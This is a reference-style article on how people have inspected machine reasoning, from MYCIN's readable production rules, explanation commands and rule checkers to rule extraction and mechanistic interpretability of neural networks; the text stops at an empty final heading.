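# Inspecting a machine's reasoning, from expert-system rules to neural network interpretability

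## What it means to inspect a machine's reasoning

Inspecting a machine's reasoning means finding out how a program got from its input to its conclusion, in terms that a person can follow and dispute. In the 1970s and 1980s, artificial intelligence researchers built expert systems, programs that gave advice in narrow fields such as medicine and chemistry. These programs stored specialists' knowledge as rules of the form "if this, then that". Anyone could print the rules, and a program could list the ones behind a particular piece of advice. Most artificial intelligence now runs on neural networks, which store what they have learned as numbers. A training procedure sets these numbers, and a reader can learn almost nothing from a printout of them. Two lines of research have tried to produce readable accounts of what these networks do. Rule extraction derives if-then rules, or something similar,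 from a trained network. Mechanistic interpretability explains a network's behaviour by the internal parts and causal steps that produce it.

The demand for inspecting a program's reasoning came partly from people who were responsible for the results. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* points out that a doctor who acts on a program's advice is morally and legally responsible for it. The team behind MYCIN, a 1970s Stanford program that advised doctors on treating infections, wrote that chapter. The team later surveyed 200 physicians, who rated good explanations as the most important requirement for such a program.

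### Symbolic systems

A symbolic system works on symbols that stand for things people already have names for, such as a fever or a bacterium, and combines them by explicit rules. An expert system of this type has two main parts, which another chapter by the MYCIN team, *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, sets out. The knowledge base is the store of facts and associations about the subject. The inference engine is the mechanism that applies them to a case. Most of MYCIN's knowledge base consisted of production rules: if-then statements that a program stores as data and applies when their conditions hold. Two toy rules are enough to settle whether a patient needs a lumbar puncture, a test of the fluid around the spinal cord:

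```
IF the patient has a fever AND a stiff neck, THEN meningitis is likely.
IF meningitis is likely, THEN order a lumbar puncture.
```

An inference engine can run these rules in either direction. Forward chaining starts from the data. Fever and a stiff neck satisfy the first rule, and its conclusion satisfies the second, which orders a lumbar puncture. Backward chaining starts from the goal. To decide whether to order a lumbar puncture, the engine looks for a rule that ends in that order. That rule depends on whether meningitis is likely, so the engine looks for a rule about meningitis and then asks the user about fever and a stiff neck. The logic is the same in both directions. MYCIN mostly worked backward, which suits a consultation because each question helps settle a specific goal.

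Davis and King describe the machinery as a loop in *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*. Alongside its rules, the program keeps a working store of facts about the current case. The engine picks a rule that matches those facts, carries out the rule's action, which changes the facts, and then repeats the process. A rule trace is a record of which rules the program applied, in what order, and to what effect. In the toy example, the trace for a patient with both signs has two entries.

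Davis and King attribute much of MYCIN's ability to explain itself to this format, because a program can access separate rules far more easily than the same knowledge embedded in ordinary procedures. MYCIN was also written in LISP, which treats programs as data, so other parts of the system could fetch the same rule that the engine ran, translate it into English and show it to the doctor.

### Neural networks

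A neural network contains no such statements. It consists of units, each of which holds a single number, and of connections between units. Every connection has a weight, a number that fixes how strongly one unit affects another. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, describe the layered form. Input units encode the case, output units encode the answer, and hidden units sit in between. To get the value of a unit, multiply the value of each unit that feeds it by the weight on the connection, add the products, add a constant (the bias), and pass the total through a function that squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. A common choice is σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). A network with one hidden unit, h, can decide the lumbar puncture case too:

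```
h = σ(4.1 × fever + 3.9 × stiff neck − 6.0)
y = σ(7.2 × h − 3.5)
```

Each input is 1 if the sign is present and 0 if it is absent, and a y above 0.5 counts as an order for the test. With both signs, h is 0.88 and y is 0.94. Fever alone gives a y of 0.07, a stiff neck alone gives 0.06, and neither sign gives 0.03. The network gives the same result as the two rules for all four combinations of signs.

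The weights above are made up. In practice, a training procedure finds them by correcting errors. It starts with small random weights, runs the network on examples with known answers, and measures the total error E as half the sum of the squared differences between actual and desired outputs. It then uses backpropagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus backward from the output layer, to compute how E would change with each weight w. The procedure adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, Δw = −ε · ∂E/∂w, where ε is a small step size, and repeats the cycle, often thousands of times. The examples specify values for the input and output units but not for the hidden units, so the training procedure determines what the hidden units represent.

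People can sometimes work out what a network has learned after it is trained. Rumelhart and his co-authors trained a network with six input units and two hidden units to detect whether a row of six on-off values is symmetrical about its middle. Training took 1,425 sweeps through all 64 possible rows. Afterwards, the weights from mirror-image positions to each hidden unit were equal in size and opposite in sign, so the inputs from a symmetrical row cancelled to zero. Both hidden units then stayed off, and the output unit, which has a positive bias, came on. The weights on each side were in the ratio 1:2:4, so each of the eight possible half-rows had a different total that only its mirror image could cancel. For any other row, one of the hidden units came on and suppressed the output.

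The explanation is complete and rather elegant, but the whole network has only seventeen parameters, including biases, and the readers already understood symmetry. *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Bau, 2024) quotes Alan Turing's 1950 warning that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

### Five kinds of inspection

People mean several different things by inspecting a program, and a system can permit some of them and not others. The comparison in the following sections uses five: reading the stored knowledge, tracing one decision, checking the whole for gaps and conflicts, repairing a part, and asking for a justification. The scheme is this reference's own. (The MYCIN team also drew up a list of five, but theirs gives reasons for wanting explanations: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion.)

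Three of the kinds appear in a 1973 essay by Gorry that the MYCIN team credits with a large influence on its work. Gorry belonged to a group at MIT whose program gave advice on diagnosing acute kidney failure. The program made good decisions, but Gorry was still dissatisfied. He wrote that a user must be able to find out easily what the program knows about a subject (reading), and that the program must identify the steps and facts in a deduction (tracing) so that an expert can correct them (repairing).

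Reading means examining the knowledge base without considering a particular patient. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* reports that the infection specialists who worked on MYCIN could easily examine and criticise individual rules. In the toy network, the equivalent of the knowledge base is a list of five numbers.

Tracing follows a single case. The network is easier to trace than its reputation suggests, because every intermediate value can be printed. For a patient with both signs, the hidden unit h is 0.88 and the output is 0.94, but the 0.88 has no agreed meaning. With one hidden unit and four possible patients, it is easy to guess that h stands for "meningitis is likely" and to check the guess. This is much harder in large networks, which usually spread each concept over many units (a distributed representation).

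Checking the whole is different from either because it involves comparing pieces of knowledge with one another. The two toy rules are incomplete because they don't cover a patient with a stiff neck, a rash and no fever. Suppose a colleague adds a rule that fever and a stiff neck make influenza likely and meningitis unlikely. That rule conflicts with the first one, and an inspector can find the conflict before the system is used on any patient. The book on the MYCIN experiments has a chapter on completeness and consistency.

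If a hospital wants no lumbar puncture when the pressure inside the patient's skull is high, someone can repair the rules by adding that condition to the second rule and leaving the first alone. If the hospital wants the network to order the test for a stiff neck without fever, raising the constant from −6.0 to −3.0 works, because y rises to 0.83. But the same change raises y to 0.87 for a patient with only a fever, so the network would also order the test for people with influenza. Repairing the network is difficult because one number affects many decisions, although with only five numbers a careful engineer would soon find a better edit, such as raising the 3.9 instead.

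The last is justification, the reason a rule or step is correct. The trace shows that the program applied the first rule, but not why a stiff neck should point to meningitis. A doctor could explain that the disease inflames the membranes around the brain and spinal cord and that bending the neck stretches them, but neither toy rule contains any of this.

People have long written readable rules without justifying them. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* mentions a collection of 20,000 to 30,000 Babylonian tablets, about a fifth of which contain if-then rules for everyday life, some of them medical. According to one, a man who accidentally steps on a lizard and kills it will defeat his adversary. The rule is easy to read, and an inference engine could apply it and log the result, even though it has no justification. Being able to read rules and trace their use is therefore valuable mainly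 because it lets a competent person see what to object to.

### Kuhn loss

Philosophers of science use the term "Kuhn loss" for cases where one scientific framework replaces another and some of the older one's solutions or explanations are lost. The term comes from the work of the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he held that the new theory keeps nearly all of the old one's power to solve quantitative problems but may lose qualitative explanations.

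The standard example of a Kuhn loss comes from chemistry. Eighteenth-century chemists held that metals resemble one another because all of them contain phlogiston, a substance released by burning. Lavoisier's oxygen chemistry discarded both phlogiston and that explanation. According to Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, standards then changed, and for much of the nineteenth century nobody faulted a chemical theory for failing to explain the qualities of compounds. In the twentieth century chemists returned to the question and answered it with great success, using quantum mechanics instead of phlogiston. Chang's *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* shows that the changeover was also slower and more divided than usually told, listing many able chemists who held out or remained undecided after 1789. Whether the move from rules to networks was a Kuhn loss is left to the end of the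 comparison, but the chemical case suggests that a question can return after a long absence and get a quite different kind of answer.

### From MYCIN to mechanistic interpretability

The first journal article on MYCIN, published in 1973, described a rudimentary explanation command, and by late 1976 the system's builders considered its explanation features highly polished. Backpropagation reached a wide audience in October 1986 through the paper by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, and attempts to combine expert systems with neural networks soon followed. *A Neural Network with Expert System Functionality* (European Patent Office, 1994) cites Gallant's February 1988 article on connectionist expert systems and a July 1988 conference paper on an expert system containing a neural network. Gallant's system justified its conclusions with if-then rules, although it stored none, and rule extraction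 is conventionally traced to it. By December 1995 the field was large enough for Andrews, Diederich and Tickle to publish *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks*. They warned that trained networks might never reach their full potential without some capacity for explanation.

As networks grew, they encoded more rules, until the extracted lists were themselves too long for anyone to understand, according to *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024). After 2012, when an image-recognition network called AlexNet far outperformed its rivals, researchers moved to models that were much more capable but also much more opaque. Many settled for pictures of what a network responded to, or for correlations between its internal values and known concepts. Around 2017, some began to intervene directly, forcing a unit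 on or off and measuring how the output changed. This approach spread widely from 2020, and mechanistic interpretability in its present form dates from about then. But Mueller and colleagues suggest that the 1986 paper, in which a symmetry network was read by hand, was arguably the first study of this type.

Researchers are again producing readable accounts of how machines reach their outputs, after a gap in which the most capable systems had none. In the older systems, a production rule was part of the program and also a claim about medicine that a specialist had made and could defend. An account of a trained network's insides is instead a researcher's hypothesis about the machine. That hypothesis may be wrong, and even a correct one may describe faulty medical reasoning. It is therefore unclear whether researchers are recovering what the field lost.

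## Reading rules and questioning a decision in MYCIN

MYCIN's explanation facility began as a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe, who built the program as a doctoral project, added a command called RULE that displayed the rule behind the question MYCIN was asking. It displayed the rule in LISP, so it mainly helped programmers. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, people at the project's weekly meetings noticed that an English version would give a doctor at least part of the reason for a question, and the team wrote a translator. By 1975 Randall Davis had extended RULE into two commands, WHY and HOW, which let the user move up and down the whole chain of reasoning.

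### Rules in LISP and in English

Rule 009 helps to identify an organism grown from a patient's culture. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, give both the form that the program stored and the English that it printed:

| Stored in LISP | Printed in English |
|---|---|
| `($AND (SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG)` | IF: 1) The gram stain of the organism is gramneg, and |
| `(SAME CNTXT MORPH COCCUS))` | 2) The morphology of the organism is coccus |
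| `(CONCLUDE CNTXT IDENTITY NEISSERIA TALLY 800)` | THEN: There is strongly suggestive evidence (.8) that the identity of the organism is Neisseria |

A gram stain is a dye test that sorts bacteria into two groups, and a coccus is a round bacterium. CNTXT refers to whichever organism the program is considering.

MYCIN generated the English for this rule from templates. The team built all the rules from 60 primitive functions, such as SAME and CONCLUDE, and gave each function a template with blanks for its arguments. The template for CONCLUDE had five positions: the object, the attribute, the value, the certainty of the premise and the strength of the rule. Attributes also had their own phrases. The phrase for an organism's identity was "the identity of *", and the translator replaced the asterisk with "the organism" and added the value. It chose the opening words according to the rule's strength: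 "strongly suggestive" for 0.8 or more, "suggestive" from 0.4 up to 0.8, and "weakly suggestive" below that. In *Details of the Consultation System*, Shortliffe works through several translations and admits that one is in "somewhat stilted English".

The knowledge base grew from 200 rules to almost 500 by 1978. A new rule made from existing primitives needed no new text. The templates also made the rules searchable. To find every rule that could identify Neisseria, the program took the rules listed under IDENTITY and kept those with NEISSERIA in the value position.

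### From a goal to a question

Every consultation started from Rule 092, which recommends treatment if the patient has an organism that requires it. MYCIN found the facts needed to test that condition by backward chaining, using two procedures that call each other. The MONITOR checks a rule's conditions in order and calls FINDOUT when a fact is missing. If the fact is something a doctor could read off a laboratory report, such as a gram stain, FINDOUT asks the user first and tries rules only if the user doesn't know. For matters of judgement, such as whether an organism is a contaminant, it tries rules first. To try a rule, FINDOUT passes it to the MONITOR, which may call FINDOUT again if other facts are missing.

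Under MYCIN's rules, an organism requires treatment if it is causing significant disease, and it is probably significant if it came from a normally sterile part of the body. MYCIN had no rule for inferring where a culture came from, so it asked the doctor. The whole consultation started from Rule 092, and every question could be traced back to it through a chain of goals.

Few of the rules were certain, so each carried a certainty factor, a number from −1 (disproved) to +1 (definitely true) that reflected the judgement of the expert who supplied the rule. Facts had certainty factors too, and MYCIN gave a doctor's answer a factor of 1 unless the doctor entered a different one.

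In MYCIN, a premise is only as certain as its least certain condition, and a condition at 0.2 or below counts as false. The program multiplies the certainty of the premise by the strength of the rule to get the certainty of the conclusion. In an example of Shortliffe's, the three conditions of a rule have certainties of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, so the premise gets 0.6. The rule has a strength of 0.8, so the conclusion gets 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If another rule supports the same conclusion, the program combines two positive certainties x and y as x + y(1 − x), so each new piece of evidence closes part of the remaining distance to 1. In one consultation that Scott and colleagues reproduce, the doctor had put the chance of E. coli at 0.3, and three rules raised it to 0.47, then 0.55, then 0.74. The doctor could list these steps afterwards, each with the number of the last question MYCIN had asked before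 it.

The meaning of the factors was less clear. The team first tried to treat them as probabilities but gradually gave up a purely probabilistic reading, as *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* records. Heckerman and Shortliffe, in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, later described the scheme's theoretical and practical limits and argued for belief networks, a similar representation based on probability theory. A doctor could therefore check every multiplication behind the 0.74 without learning how often conclusions with that score were right.

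### WHY and HOW

During a consultation MYCIN built a record called the history tree. Each node is a goal, stored with the question or the rules that the program used to pursue it. For each rule, the record shows whether it succeeded and, if not, why it failed. When testing a rule raises a new goal, that goal hangs beneath the one the rule was serving. Here is part of the tree for one organism, simplified from the version that Scott and colleagues print:

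```
IDENTITY of ORGANISM-1        question 7; Rule 009 failed; Rule 003 succeeded
 |-- GRAM of ORGANISM-1       question 11; no rules
 |-- CATEGORY of ORGANISM-1   Rule 037 succeeded
      |-- HOSPITAL-ACQUIRED   question 15; no rules
```

The published tree shows Rule 009 failing on its first condition, which is probably an error. That condition requires a gram-negative organism, and this one was gram-negative. The second condition should have failed instead, because the organism was a rod. A reader can spot the mistake by comparing the rule with the record.

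Question 15 asks whether the patient acquired the infection in hospital. In the recorded consultation, the user types WHY instead of answering. The program starts from the HOSPITAL-ACQUIRED node, moves up to its parent, CATEGORY, and fetches the rule that links the two, Rule 037. It prints the higher goal and then the rule in English, separating the conditions that already hold from those still open. The organism is already known to be gram-negative, a rod, and facultative, meaning that it can live with or without oxygen. The open condition is that the patient did not acquire the infection in hospital. The doctor can therefore see, before answering, that a "no" would complete the rule's conditions and give evidence at 0.8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes E. coli, and evidence at 0.1 that it is Pseudomonas aeruginosa.

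The user types WHY again, and the program repeats the operation one level higher. The parent of CATEGORY is IDENTITY, and Rule 003 connects them. One of the rule's conditions already holds, because the blood culture came from a sterile source. The other compares the organism with the members of its category on certain properties, and any member that matches becomes a candidate with a factor of 0.9. The user could keep typing WHY until the program reached the top goal.

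HOW goes the other way, down the chain of reasoning. The program numbers the lines it prints so that the user can challenge any of them. With HOW 1.3, the user asks about the third condition of Rule 037, that the organism is facultative. The program looks up how it reached that value and finds Rule 027, which had given 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic. With HOW 1.1, the user asks about the gram stain. The GRAM node contains a question but no rules, so the program replies, "You said so [question 11]." Every chain ends in something a person supplied, either a specialist's rule or a fact the doctor typed in.

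These answers are exact because the translator works from the same LISP form of Rule 037 that the interpreter executes, so the English changes whenever the rule does. Shortliffe prints an earlier version of Rule 037 that did not mention hospitals and required an aerobic organism whose identity was still uncertain. By the time of the recorded consultation, both the conditions and their English translation had changed. A wrong phrase in a template could still make a translation misleading, but it would appear in every rule that used the template, so the specialists reading the rules had a good chance of noticing it.

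The guarantee does not cover the whole program. Programmers wrote their own knowledge of how the rule interpreter worked into a set of explanation routines, each of which handled one type of question. Scott and colleagues made no attempt to have these routines read the interpreter's code. If somebody had changed the interpreter without updating the routines, MYCIN's explanation of why it had skipped a rule could have been false even though it displayed the rule correctly.

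The same routines let a doctor type questions in ordinary English, which the program matched against about 50 patterns and a dictionary of roughly 1,400 words. The doctor could also ask why the program had not done something. When asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, the program retrieved every rule that could have identified that organism and found only Rule 033. It reported that it had never tried the rule because the second condition, a round shape, was already false. The doctor could then ask why the shape was not round. In another case, the program had skipped Rule 112 because the rule needed the organism's identity, which the program was still trying to find, so using it would have been circular. On request, it printed the whole circle, rule by rule. "Why not?" questions are hard for most programs to answer, but MYCIN could answer them because it had a finite list of rules for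 any conclusion and could check what had stopped each one.

### Following an error back to a rule

Gorry had asked in 1973 for programs that an expert could correct. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) describes TEIRESIAS, a system that worked alongside MYCIN and let an expert correct it. Davis demonstrates TEIRESIAS on a case from December 1975, in which MYCIN had attributed a patient's blood infection to E. coli or Pseudomonas aeruginosa. The expert rejected Pseudomonas and said the list should also have included Klebsiella pneumoniae and a species of Proteus.

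TEIRESIAS went back through the consultation record and displayed the rule behind the Pseudomonas conclusion, Rule 184, which applies only when the organism's category is unknown. The expert accepted the rule but said it should not have applied here, because the program should have classified the organism as one of the Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS then displayed the two rules that could have classified it that way, Rules 116 and 050, and starred the condition that had blocked each one. The expert agreed that both rules were correct and that neither should have applied in this case. A rule therefore had to be missing, and the exchange had already established what it had to conclude and which patient it had to fit.

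The expert typed the rule in English: if the patient has a primary infection of the blood and the culture came from a normally sterile site, there is evidence at 0.8 for Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS misread the two conditions as four, and the expert deleted the extra ones. TEIRESIAS also compared the new rule with a statistical summary of the existing rules on the subject. Rules that mentioned the site and the infection usually also mentioned where the organism had entered the body, so TEIRESIAS offered to add a condition about that, and the expert accepted. TEIRESIAS saved the result as Rule 383, together with its author, the date and the reason for adding it, and ran the case again. The list was now E. coli, Klebsiella and Proteus. The new rule had fixed three errors, because knowing the category disabled Rule 184 and enabled another rule that named the two missing organisms.

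The demonstration is impressive, but Davis created the fault himself by deleting an existing rule, and the log lists "Dr. Davis" as the author of the replacement. The example shows that the method works when a single rule is missing and the rest are sound, but it doesn't show how often doctors could repair faults that arose naturally. Davis himself recommends adding rules one at a time mainly in the later stages of building a system, and he calls the effect of a new rule on all the others a difficult problem that he had considered only briefly.

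### Checking a whole rule set

Rerunning one case doesn't show how a new rule will affect other patients' cases. Running many cases helps, but Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, point out that even hundreds of tests rarely guarantee a correct knowledge base. Their program, first described in 1982 and apparently the earliest of its kind, compared the rules with one another without running any patient cases. They wrote it for ONCOCIN, an expert system that advised doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic on treating patients in trials of experimental therapies.

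The checker looked for four faults. Two rules conflict if they apply in the same situation but reach different conclusions, and they are redundant if they reach the same one. One rule subsumes another if both reach the same conclusion but the other has extra conditions, so it applies whenever the other does. A rule is missing if a situation requires a conclusion that no rule provides. To find them, the checker collected all the rules that set the same parameter in the same context, listed every combination of their conditions in a table, and marked which rules applied to each combination.

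One such table was for the reduced dose of the cancer drug cytoxan within a particular drug combination. The dose depended on whether the patient's blood counts were acceptable, whether this was the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether it was the first cycle after significant radiation. Each condition has two possible values in the table, which makes eight cases. The checker found a pair of redundant rules, a pair in conflict (Rules 600 and 69), and two cases that no rule covered. For one of these, a patient in the first cycle with poor blood counts and no recent radiation, it drafted a rule and left the dose blank for the expert to fill in.

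A person still had to judge the results, because only a conflict is always an error. An apparent gap may be a situation that cannot occur, such as a pregnant man, and an expert may have written two overlapping rules on purpose so that the stricter one adds a little weight. Exhaustive tables also suited ONCOCIN better than MYCIN. In ONCOCIN every value was certain, so a patient fitted exactly one row of a table. With MYCIN's certainty factors, several rows can be partly true at once, and Davis noted that it isn't clear what counts as an inconsistency for such rules.

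Suwa and colleagues report that running the checker regularly during ONCOCIN's development turned up rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked, as well as conflicts and redundancies, but they do not say how many. Most of the conflicts and redundancies arose because someone had given a rule the wrong context. Once, the program proposed a rule for a meaningless combination, and the team's discussion of it led them to realise that several yes-or-no attributes would make more sense as values of a single attribute. The engineers and specialists also found the tables much easier to read than the individual rules. A later program called CHECK, described in *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness*, also searched for unnecessary conditions and circular chains of rules.

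### What physicians asked for

The Stanford group's survey, in which physicians put explanation first, took place in 1980. Teach and Shortliffe report in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* that they surveyed 85 physicians who had registered for a Stanford course on medical computing. They also wrote to 149 physicians on the Stanford faculty or in affiliated practices and got 61 replies. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* later gave the total as 200 instead of 146.

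The physicians rated 15 statements about what a consultation program should be able to do, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Explaining its decisions rated highest, with a mean of 1.42, followed by being portable and available at any time, at 1.14. The statement that a program should never make an incorrect diagnosis got −0.45, and only the statement that a program should become the standard for acceptable medical practice scored lower, at −0.80. The physicians did not demand perfect diagnosis, which they could hardly have expected from a human consultant either, but the negative score doesn't mean they were indifferent to accuracy.

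The ranking held across specialties and levels of computing experience, and among the registrants who repeated the questionnaire after the course. But nearly all the respondents had academic ties, and more than half had chosen to attend a course on the subject, so Teach and Shortliffe were cautious about applying the results to American physicians in general. The survey measured what people wanted from a program, not whether explanations helped them catch bad advice. It also didn't establish what physicians would accept as an explanation. MYCIN could show the rules it had used to reach its advice, but not the medical reasons for those rules.

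## What readable rules did not reveal

William Clancey built GUIDON at Stanford to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. He assumed that students could learn from the rules whatever specialists had put into them. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey (1983) admits he was surprised by how little MYCIN's explanations helped students. The WHY and HOW commands did not explain why a rule was true, or why a doctor would think of it at that point in the case.

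### Why a rule is true

One of MYCIN's rules was not to prescribe tetracycline, an antibiotic, to a child under eight. Readers could understand the rule, but they couldn't work out the reason for it from the program. The drug binds to growing bones and teeth, a process known as chelation, and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN prescribed correctly without containing any facts about chelation or teeth.

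The missing reason matters when a case is unusual. If an infection is likely to kill a child and tetracycline would cure it, a doctor who knows that the rule against the drug is meant to prevent stained teeth will prescribe it anyway. Someone who knows only the rule can't tell whether breaking it would be reckless. Clancey also describes an outbreak of *Coccidioides* meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area. People normally caught the organism by visiting the San Joaquin Valley, but freak winds had carried it to patients who had never been there. The rule about travel failed, but doctors could still make sense of these cases because the disease itself worked as usual.

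Clancey found that the specialists often did not know the reasons missing from their rules. Physicians who trusted a rule from experience and followed it every day frequently could not explain why it was correct, or took so long to explain it that they were evidently not recalling steps they normally went through. They no longer went through the intermediate reasoning because it was the same in every case.

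The explanations people do give are sometimes false. Low glucose in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord points to bacterial meningitis, and generations of medical students have remembered this by imagining bacteria eating the glucose. Biological research has discredited this explanation, but it still helps students remember the rule.

A justification also has no obvious place to stop. A full account of the tetracycline rule soon gets into the theory of chemical bonds, which hardly anyone wants. Clancey argues that an explanation satisfies people when it reaches a pattern they already know. Most reasons for withholding an antibiotic involve some undesirable change in the body, so "it discolours the teeth" is enough, and nobody needs to be told why that is undesirable. The right justification therefore depends on who is asking, which is not true of a rule trace.

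### What the order of the rules concealed

Clancey's main example is Rule 543, the steroids rule. It applies if the patient has meningitis, only circumstantial evidence is available (no laboratory has identified the organism), the meningitis is bacterial, and the patient is taking corticosteroids. It then suggests *E. coli* at 0.4, *Klebsiella pneumoniae* at 0.2, and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. Clancey distinguishes four types of knowledge that a teacher would need in order to explain this rule, only one of which MYCIN stored openly:

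| Type of knowledge | Content for the steroids rule | Where it was in MYCIN |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy: what to consider, and when | Look for factors that widen the range of possible causes | Implicit in the order of conditions |
| Structure: how the concepts fit together | Steroids are one of several things that weaken a patient's defences, and weakened patients get unusual infections | Mostly implicit |
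| Inference rule: what follows from what | Steroids suggest a certain group of bacteria | Rule 543 |
| Support: why the inference is correct | Steroids impair the immune response, so bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body can cause infection | Absent |

The strategy was hard to see because it was implicit in the order of a rule's conditions. The order makes no logical difference, since all four conditions of Rule 543 must hold. But MYCIN checks them in order, so it determines whether the patient has meningitis before checking whether the meningitis is bacterial, and it considers steroids last. Clancey mentions a pattern of 40 rules that share their first three conditions. Together, such rules take the program from infection to meningitis, then to bacterial meningitis, and finally to particular bacteria. This is a sensible way to make a diagnosis, but no rule describes it, and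 MYCIN could not explain why it had checked for meningitis first.

Some conditions in MYCIN's rules weren't medical evidence. Rule 535 concerns alcoholism as a risk factor for certain types of meningitis, and one of its conditions is that the patient is over 17. That condition was there to stop MYCIN from asking whether a child was an alcoholic. But it looks exactly like the condition about alcoholism, so a reader might conclude that age affects which bacteria infect an alcoholic.

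When several rules could settle the same goal, MYCIN tried them in numerical order, which was the order in which the Stanford researchers had entered them. This order reflected no medical strategy, so a student could not have learned a doctor's method from it. MYCIN could ask about alcoholism before steroids simply because rule 535 comes before rule 543. In one consultation that Clancey reproduces, the questions jump from brain surgery to crowded living conditions, then to alcohol, an inflamed throat and burns.

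The rules' vocabulary was also less clear than it looked. Over time, the rule writers came to use "significance" both for evidence that the patient had an infection and for a culture that was free of contamination. The program still reached the right conclusions, but the double meaning made the rules harder to understand and change.

Clancey's group reorganised the rules into a new system, NEOMYCIN, that stated the strategy separately. One of its general instructions is to pursue the unusual causes of a disease if there are any, and the program looks those causes up in a classification of diseases. Untangling the old rules took many hours of consultation with the people who had written them, even though these programs were supposed to be the readable ones. NEOMYCIN's improvements concerned strategy and structure. None of the programs Clancey compared, which included systems for chemistry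 and speech recognition as well as medicine, represented the support for its rules.

Clancey did not think a program should necessarily reason from this support. Many steps in an infection can't be observed, and a doctor who tried to confirm each of them would be very slow. Doctors mostly go from symptoms to likely causes by association, then use the causal story to check that everything fits. If that is right, a sound justification can be quite different from a description of how the doctor or program reached the answer.

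### Writing a program from its reasons

William Swartout worked on the problem of missing support at MIT. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) compares an expert system to a cook who follows a recipe without knowing why it calls for baking powder. The cake turns out fine, but the recipe leaves out the knowledge used to write it. To solve this, Swartout had a computer write the expert system from medical knowledge and record why it wrote each part.

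The test case was a program that advised doctors on digitalis, a heart drug whose effective dose is not far below its poisonous one. An earlier version could translate its own code into English, with mixed results. When a user asked how it had dealt with a patient's underactive thyroid, the answer listed several steps of internal bookkeeping and said that a "factor of reduction" had been set to 0.67. It didn't explain that this meant a lower dose, or why the dose should be lower. In informal trials in 1979, medical students and fellows who used the program wanted that kind of explanation. One asked why it was recommending a temporary reduction, and Swartout had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug.

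XPLAIN begins with a domain model, a network of textbook facts about cause and effect in the body that contains no advice. For example, too much digitalis, low blood potassium and high blood calcium each increase automaticity, the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat.

The advice comes from domain principles, which are general methods with blanks in them. This is a simplified version of one:

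```
GOAL:       anticipate the toxicity of a DRUG
RATIONALE:  a FINDING causes a DANGEROUS CHANGE, and
            an increase in the DRUG causes the same change
METHOD:     if the FINDING is present, reduce the dose;
            otherwise, maintain the dose
```

An automatic programmer, the Writer, combines the two. It starts from the goal of administering digitalis and breaks it into more specific goals, one of which is to anticipate toxicity. It then finds the principle above and searches the domain model for anything that fits the rationale. Low potassium and high calcium both fit, because each can lead to ventricular fibrillation, as can extra digitalis. The Writer fills in the principle once for each, producing one piece of code that lowers the dose for low potassium and another that lowers it for high calcium.

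The Writer still has to determine what should happen to a patient with both problems. It uses the domain model again to check that neither condition causes the other, since otherwise it would reduce the dose twice for a single problem. It also checks that having both is worse than having one. Both tests succeed, so it puts the two reductions one after the other. It requires each reduction to multiply the dose by a fraction, because repeated subtraction could produce a negative dose. In one of Swartout's examples, a patient's calcium is 13, above the threshold of 11, and the program multiplies a dose of 0.25 by 0.8 to get 0.20.

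The Writer continues until every goal is an elementary operation, such as a multiplication. It keeps the whole tree of goals, which Swartout calls the refinement structure, along with the facts that matched each principle. The operations at the bottom of the tree form the finished program, and everything above them records why they are there.

XPLAIN reads its justifications from this record. If the program asks for the patient's potassium level and the doctor types "why?", XPLAIN first reports the goal above the current step, which is to anticipate digitalis toxicity. It then translates the matching facts: low potassium increases automaticity, which may lead to ventricular fibrillation, and digitalis also increases automaticity. Finally, it describes the step itself, reducing the dose if potassium is low. If the doctor then asks about calcium, XPLAIN gives a shorter answer and points out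 the similarity to potassium. It also leaves out bookkeeping steps, which the principles mark as of interest only to programmers.

The best evidence for the method is an error it exposed. The old program had treated myxedema, an underactive thyroid, as a condition that made patients more sensitive to digitalis. When Swartout tried to express this in the domain model, myxedema failed the test for combining with the other sensitivities. The medical literature showed that it instead slows the kidneys' removal of digitalis, so the drug accumulates. Myxedema therefore belonged in the program's calculation of how fast the body excretes the drug. The old program could display the faulty step in full, but apparently nobody had objected to it.

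This method took a lot of preparation because someone had to set out the causal facts and general methods behind the program. Swartout describes deciding how to represent them as a major effort, though writing the program was relatively easy after that. The method also can't readily explain an existing program, because an analyser would need much the same medical knowledge as the Writer and would have to guess which of several possible reasons the original programmer had in mind.

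Even for digitalis, XPLAIN rewrote only major portions of the old program, and the parts that assessed improvement and modelled excretion remained to be done. It could not explain the tests it used to combine dose reductions, although whether two conditions add to each other's danger is a medical question. Its causal links had no numerical strengths, so it could not justify multiplying the dose by 0.8 rather than 0.7. The links were also asserted without any underlying explanation, so if a doctor asked why low potassium increases automaticity, the program had no answer.

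Few commercial systems of the period reasoned from basic principles. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, judged that programs that did so were usually too slow for large practical problems and were confined to research. Systems in the middle ground, which stored experts' knowledge explicitly, mostly relied on ready-made tactics. XPLAIN partly avoided the speed problem by reasoning only once, when it wrote the program, but it still required the labour of collecting the principles.

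### Thousands of rules

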